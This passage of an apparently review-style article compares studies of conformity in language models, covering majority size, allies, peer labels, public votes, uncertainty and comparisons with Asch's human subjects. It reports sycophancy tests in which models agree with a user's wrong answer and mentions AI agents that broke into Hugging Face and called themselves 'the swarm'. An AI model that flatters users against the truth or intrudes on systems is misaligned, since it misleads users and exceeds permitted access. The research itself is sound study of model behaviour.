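Bajaj and Tiganj's results are the easiest to reconcile with the rest, because Soffer and colleagues' human participants had no claim to expertise, and the models leaned towards the LLM when the alternative was only a friend.

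The conflict over chatbots remains, because Bellina and colleagues also compared chatbots with people who had no special expertise. Differences between the models probably don't explain the conflict, since both studies tested the same three Gemma 3 models and closely related Qwen models.

Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may assume unlabelled participants are human. This could explain why human majorities had about the same influence as unlabelled ones, since any tendency to give humans less weight would affect both. They also suggest that training models to take human input seriously may stop them from giving human peers less weight than they otherwise would. Neither idea explains why the two studies disagree about chatbots. If models treat unlabelled participants as human, both studies compared AI peers with human ones and got opposite results.

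The most promising difference is what the subject model is told about itself. Bellina and colleagues replaced the word "participants" with "chatbots" but did not tell the model that it was an AI too. Soffer and colleagues told it that it was an AI assistant and that some of the others were "like you". In the credential experiment, with the peers' labels held fixed, telling the model that it shared the majority's standing raised conformity by 3.9 points when the majority had the credential and by 5.6 points when it did not. AI majorities raised conformity by 4.2 points above the baseline, so the statement of shared membership could account for the whole increase.

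This is an inference, because neither study tested the AI label both with and without the statement. The word "chatbot" and the use of pictures may also have made Bellina and colleagues' AI peers seem less reliable. If the statement is responsible, though, a model's trust in other AI systems depends on whether something in its context presents them as its own kind. This framing need not come from a designer. Soffer and colleagues note that the AI agents that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had begun to call themselves "the swarm".

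## Why models yield, and how far the human comparison holds

Several processes could lead a language model to repeat its peers' wrong answer. It may treat their answers as evidence, copy text that the prompt repeats, respond to social pressure somewhat as people do, or recognise Asch's experiment and reproduce its famous result. Each explanation predicts something different when the majority grows, when an ally appears or when the peers' label changes:

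| Explanation | More wrong peers | One correct ally | Source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | Steady rise, with most yielding where the model is unsure | Same effect as removing two opponents | Matter if they say something about accuracy |
| Repeated text | Rise with each repetition | Small reduction | No effect |
| Something like normative influence | Rise | Large reduction, because the model no longer stands alone | More conformity to the model's own group |
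| Recognition of Asch's study | Almost no effect from one peer, levelling off after three | Conformity nearly disappears | Depends on which later studies the model knows |

More than one of these processes could be at work, even in the same model, so a failed prediction may mean only that an explanation is incomplete.

### Evidence and uncertainty

If peers' answers work as evidence, a model should yield most when it is least confident in its own answer. Zhu and colleagues compared exam questions on which a model never followed the majority, whatever its size, with questions on which it followed at least once. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave its answer when no peers appeared. Models were clearly more confident on the questions where they never yielded. The same was true of open-ended trivia, where confidence was measured by how consistently a model answered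 the same question when asked repeatedly.

Soffer and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks. For each of their twelve models, they ranked the nine tasks by how hard the other eleven models found them, so that the model's own chance errors did not affect the ranking. Models generally conformed more on harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. The same model could almost never yield on a task it solved reliably, but yield more than 60 per cent of the time on one it found difficult.

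The link between accuracy and conformity is less clear when whole models are compared. Models with higher average accuracy tended to conform less, but the correlation was statistically significant only when they reasoned before answering (−0.66), not in answer-only mode (−0.45). Twelve models are too few to treat the non-significant result as evidence that ability makes no difference.

Bellina and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that a more confident model is not necessarily harder to influence. They gave each model 500 pictures at ten levels of difficulty, which they set by making the wrong option more or less similar to the right one. When they used difficulty and the model's confidence together to predict conformity, difficulty was a strong predictor for lines, colours and dots, but confidence was not a significant predictor for any of them.

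This is a strong conclusion to draw from a comparison that holds difficulty constant. A harder picture probably increases conformity partly by making the model less sure, and the regression counts that part of the effect under difficulty. The supplementary table also gives coefficients for confidence of −0.06 for colours, −0.12 for lines and −0.19 for dots. These are not all close to zero, and the last only just misses statistical significance. The signs are hard to interpret, because the same table gives difficulty a negative coefficient while the main text gives it a positive one. The table probably measures ease instead of difficulty, in which case more confident models did conform slightly less.

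*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of uncertainty by telling models how reliable their information was. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, played a doctor, a lawyer and an investment analyst. In each role, the model received one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers. As the doctor, for example, it was told that a patient was vomiting, which pointed to appendicitis with a probability of 66.7 per cent, and that each adviser's diagnosis was equally likely to be right. The model reasoned step by step, made a decision and reported its confidence.

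Because the prompt states every probability, Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues estimated how much weight the models gave each piece of information, where 1 is correct, less than 1 is too little and more than 1 is too much. Their weights also imply how accurate the models took each source to be:

| | Law | Medicine | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy of every source | 55% | 66.7% | 70% |
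| Weight on human advisers | 1.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy this implies | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Weight on the model's own clue | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy this implies | 54% | 60% | 67% |

The models gave the advisers too much weight only in the legal task, where the information was least reliable. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift from using evidence to something like normative influence when uncertainty is high. But the overweighting was small, since a weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time as if the figure were 58 per cent.

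A simpler explanation is that the models responded too weakly to the advisers' stated accuracy. Stated accuracy varied by 15 percentage points between the tasks, but the accuracy implied by the weight the models gave the advisers varied by only 7. A model that treats every adviser as moderately reliable will overrate the poor ones and underrate the good ones, even without a social motive. This does not explain why the models gave slightly more weight to a lawyer's opinion than to their own clue when both were equally reliable. But each level of reliability appeared in only one scenario, so that difference may come from the legal setting. The clue there was a lack of direct evidence or the presence of circumstantial evidence, and a model may not weight either by its reliability alone.

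The models gave human and AI advisers almost exactly the same weight in all three tasks. Other experiments found that such labels mattered, but their prompts did not state the peers' accuracy. If models use a label to guess a peer's accuracy, the label should lose its effect once the prompt states the accuracy, as happened here. The step-by-step reasoning may also have weakened the labels' effect, since it removed most of the difference between AI and human majorities in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Stated evidence does not always override labels, though, since the older models that Bo and colleagues tested often bet on an algorithm even when its record was worse than the human's.

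Uncertainty explains which questions models yield on better than it explains how they react to particular peers. The label "Group Blue" gives no information about accuracy, yet it changed conformity considerably. Uncertainty also should not normally make a model more likely to choose the wrong answer when an ally gives the correct one.

### Repeated text

A list of peers who all choose B also repeats the letter B, and language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama 3 8B's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next word. In their example question, the model put a lot of weight on the repeated letter and chose it. When the organiser instead reported in a single sentence that everyone had chosen B, the model put less weight on the peers' choice and answered correctly.

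This is one example from one model, and high attention to a word does not prove that the word caused the answer. The fall in conformity across the whole set of questions is better evidence that repetition matters. The summary still stated that all the earlier participants agreed, and the prompt gave the model's place in the order, so the model could work out how many there were. A model that only counted answers should have yielded just as often. But the summary also changed the speaker and shortened the prompt, so repetition may not explain the entire difference.

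Models can conform without repetition. Bajaj and Tiganj stated the number of peers in one sentence, and their models still followed experts. Repetition alone also does not determine how much models conform. In Soffer and colleagues' colour experiment, the prompts repeated the same letter equally often for both groups, but the models yielded about four times as often to their own group as to the other. The frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested ignored even ten repetitions of a word that did not fit the sentence.

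A test by Zhu and colleagues helps to explain why a wrong dissenter reduces conformity. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief, by having the user suggest a wrong answer to a trivia question. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B agreed with the user 25.2 per cent of the time. When the prompt also contained a different wrong answer, this fell to 12.4 per cent, and the share of correct answers rose from 74.8 to 87.6 per cent. Dissent must therefore be able to work without interrupting a long run of identical answers, since here it contradicted only one suggestion. It may show that the first suggestion is open to doubt, or it may give the model two candidates to copy, neither of which stands out.

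The version of the model without assistant training agreed with the user much more often, 63.2 per cent of the time. Instruction tuning also reduced conformity to peers in Zhu and colleagues' models, so those models tended to yield before anyone trained them to be helpful. This is consistent with both copying from the prompt and imitating human behaviour, since both can come from learning to predict text.

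### Public and private answers

People who conform to avoid disapproval should conform more when others can see their answers. Bellina and colleagues tested whether models do too by adding a sentence to the prompt saying the other participants would or would not see the model's answer. They used 100 pairs of sentences with opposite meanings, so the result does not depend on one wording.

Most of the twelve models conformed significantly more when they read that their answer would be public. The effect was largest in Gemma 3 27B, at nearly 20 per cent. Qwen2.5 32B, which conformed strongly in the main experiments, conformed slightly less, though this change could be due to chance, so something other than publicity must explain most of its conformity.

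Bito and colleagues studied publicity in their vote on apples or bananas, where every colleague a model had consulted disagreed with it. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. One version of the prompt described a secret ballot, and another said that everyone in the group would see the model's name and vote. Two further comparisons kept the vote public and changed what would happen afterwards:

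| Comparison | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| Public vote rather than secret | 4 of 6 |
| Vote counts in a performance review rather than not | 5 of 6 |
| Colleagues are regular team members rather than temporary ones | 4 of 6 |

The three changes affected the models differently. GPT-5.1 hardly responded when its vote became public but conformed much more when the vote would count in a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the three. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its colleagues every time in the public ballot, so its response to the review probably means that it yielded *less* when the prompt ruled out a review.

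These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Bito and colleagues collected 120 votes for each condition, but they ran three of the models at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time. They also swapped the two fruits and averaged the results. For those models, the 120 votes may therefore amount to little more than two separate observations, one for each fruit. A different wording or decision could give another result, so Bellina and colleagues' 100 pairs of sentences are more convincing evidence that publicity matters.

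The comparisons also do not cleanly separate social pressure from information. The prompt about regular team members described them as peers the model had worked with before and would work with again. A familiar colleague might know better what suits the room, as well as being harder to disagree with. When Bito and colleagues varied information directly, by stating whether the peers had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting, five of the six models conformed more to the peers who had.

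A model faces no real social consequences in any of these experiments. It will not receive a performance review, and the colleagues whose approval it might lose do not exist. Statements about social consequences can still change its answer in the same direction as they change a person's, but this cannot show that the model wants approval or fears rejection. It may have learned from human writing that people with something to lose tend to go along with their colleagues, and then answered as such a person would. In a vote about a shared room, choosing what the others want may also seem considerate.

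Conformity matters to people building systems of several AI agents, even if the models have no motive for it. Telling agents in a prompt that others will see or rate their answers could make them less independent.

Training that rewards a model for pleasing its user does not obviously explain conformity either. Soffer and colleagues point out that such training gives a model no reason to seek a peer's approval, or to follow a labelled out-group less than unlabelled participants. Normative influence also predicts that an ally should greatly reduce conformity, but on average the models they tested hardly responded to one.

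Bito and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity for signs that normative and informational conformity are different processes. They recorded this activity just before the model voted, and calculated separately how it changed when the vote became public and when the peers had information about the room. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. They became more alike near the output, as one would expect if both lead to the same vote.

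The difference in the early layers is weak evidence for two kinds of conformity. One prompt change was about the ballot and the other about what the peers knew, so these layers would probably respond differently even if neither change affected the vote. A more informative comparison would include sentences about ballots and rooms that don't affect conformity.

Another of their experiments produced an effect that neither motive explains well. The prompt described past meetings in which the group had followed a speaker in a green shirt. Then a different person in a green shirt recommended a fruit. Three of the six models followed this person more often than someone in a yellow shirt, one followed less often, and two never followed either. Shirt colour is not evidence about fruit, and ignoring the person wearing the shirt carries no obvious social penalty. The three models may have continued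 the pattern in the prompt, where the group followed people in green.

### Recognition of the experiment

Many textbooks and websites describe Asch's study, so language models have almost certainly been trained on accounts of it. A model that recognises the set-up might give the wrong answer because subjects in the experiment famously did. This is different from a general habit of going along with groups, which the model could also have learned from human writing.

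To test whether a model is recalling Asch's result or responding to its peers, researchers can run the same task with and without naming his experiment in the prompt. They can also replace the lines with unfamiliar material that has the same structure. Recall should matter most when the prompt names the study or uses its original materials. An effect that appears only then would be little evidence of how a model treats its peers in ordinary work.

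The main experiments on majority size and allies provide some indirect evidence on whether models yield because they recognise Asch's experiment. Their prompts do not name Asch, although some contain strong hints. Soffer and colleagues, for instance, introduce their line task as a "visual perception study about line length judgment". But models also yield on school science, trivia and logic puzzles, which look much less like Asch's experiment. In Bellina and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 32B conformed about as much on colours and dots as on lines, although the line task is by far the best known.

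The pattern of results also doesn't fit what a model would produce if it were repeating what it had read. Textbooks report that one opponent has almost no effect and that one ally nearly eliminates conformity. In the models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, one wrong peer had at least about half the effect of four, and in Soffer and colleagues' experiment an ally usually made little difference. A model might remember only that people conform. But larger models presumably know Asch's study better, and in Soffer and colleagues' data they yield, if anything, less often.

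Recognising the test could also lower conformity, because a model may infer that the tester hopes it will resist the wrong majority. This could explain some of the low conformity rates in capable models, in which case the same models might yield more in a real discussion between agents. The experiments described here do not rule this out.

### How the level compares with people

Soffer and colleagues compare their models with the people in Asch's experiments, who conformed 32 per cent of the time. Six of the twelve models solved at least 70 per cent of the items alone, and these six yielded 10.4 per cent of the time. When the models reasoned first, eight reached that accuracy, and those eight yielded 5.5 per cent of the time. Soffer and colleagues conclude that models conform less than people except on tasks that are difficult for the models.

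The accuracy threshold has little effect on the answer-only result. The average for all twelve models is 13.3 per cent, so the six less accurate ones must average about 16 per cent, more than the other six. Most of that difference comes from one outlier, Llama 3.2 3B. Without it, the less accurate models average about 11 per cent, almost the same as the more accurate ones.

Solving 70 per cent of the items is well below the near-perfect accuracy of people matching Asch's lines alone, so lucky guesses matter here too. If a model either knows or guesses the answers to four-option questions and gets 70 per cent right, about one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. A model that gave up every correct guess but no answer it knew would have a conformity rate of 14 per cent, above the 10.4 per cent that Soffer and colleagues found. Their figure is therefore compatible with models that hardly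 ever abandon an answer they have good grounds for.

The same reasoning applies to the 14 of 108 combinations of model and task in which conformity exceeded Asch's 32 per cent. In half of them, the model had solved less than 48.5 per cent of the items when answering alone. At that accuracy, more than a third of its correct answers to four-option questions would be guesses, enough to push the conformity rate above the human figure.

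Difficulty increases conformity in both people and models, which is one of the better parallels between them. But the same task can be harder for some of them than for others. The smallest models Soffer and colleagues tested got only about half of the line judgments right when answering alone, while those with at least 27 billion parameters got 96 per cent right.

When researchers match task difficulty more carefully, the comparison can reverse. Bellina and colleagues' models were certain of every picture when alone, much like Asch's subjects, yet some followed ten wrong peers almost every time. Results for a single model can differ just as much between experiments, as they did for Qwen2.5 7B. Given this variation, it makes little sense to say that models in general conform more or less than people.

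Asch's broader way of counting errors makes less difference. Wrong options other than the majority's made up 4.4 per cent of replies across all of Soffer and colleagues' conditions, so counting them too would probably raise the models' rate by a few points.

### What the percentages describe

Asch's rate of 32 per cent is an average over 50 people, about a quarter of whom never yielded. A model's rate of 10 per cent describes one system that yields on 10 of every 100 questions. With greedy decoding, it would usually yield on the same ten if the experimenters repeated the test. The variation in its answers comes from differences between questions rather than between people.

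Testing a model more often therefore gives a more precise estimate for that model but no information about others. The closest equivalent to a sample of people would be a sample of models, and even the twelve in Soffer and colleagues' study come from only three families. Models in one family often share training data and methods, so they are more like relatives than independent participants. A confidence interval across such a group is at best a rough guide to how another company's model would behave.

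Asch's subjects also faced the same group across trials. The group's correct answers on some trials gave them a reason to trust it, and subjects who yielded early found it hard to stop. Both influences may have raised the human conformity rate. Most experiments on models leave them out because every question starts in a fresh context.

Reading answers also differs from hearing people say them. Zhu and colleagues deliberately removed cues such as eye contact by listing only the answers, and they compare their design with Crutchfield's booths. The booths are a closer match than Asch's classroom, but Crutchfield's subjects still believed that real people were answering alongside them.

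When a prompt lists the answers of absent participants, a better human comparison would be people who read the same list. Published comparisons mostly use Asch's face-to-face figure instead, so they mix the difference between people and models with the difference between facing a group and reading its answers. Comparing how people and models each respond to a change, such as an added ally, avoids some of this problem because the setting for each stays the same before and after. The weak effect of a single ally is therefore better evidence that these models differ from people than the gap between 10.4 and 32 per cent, although an ally has less conformity to reduce in a model that rarely yields to begin with.
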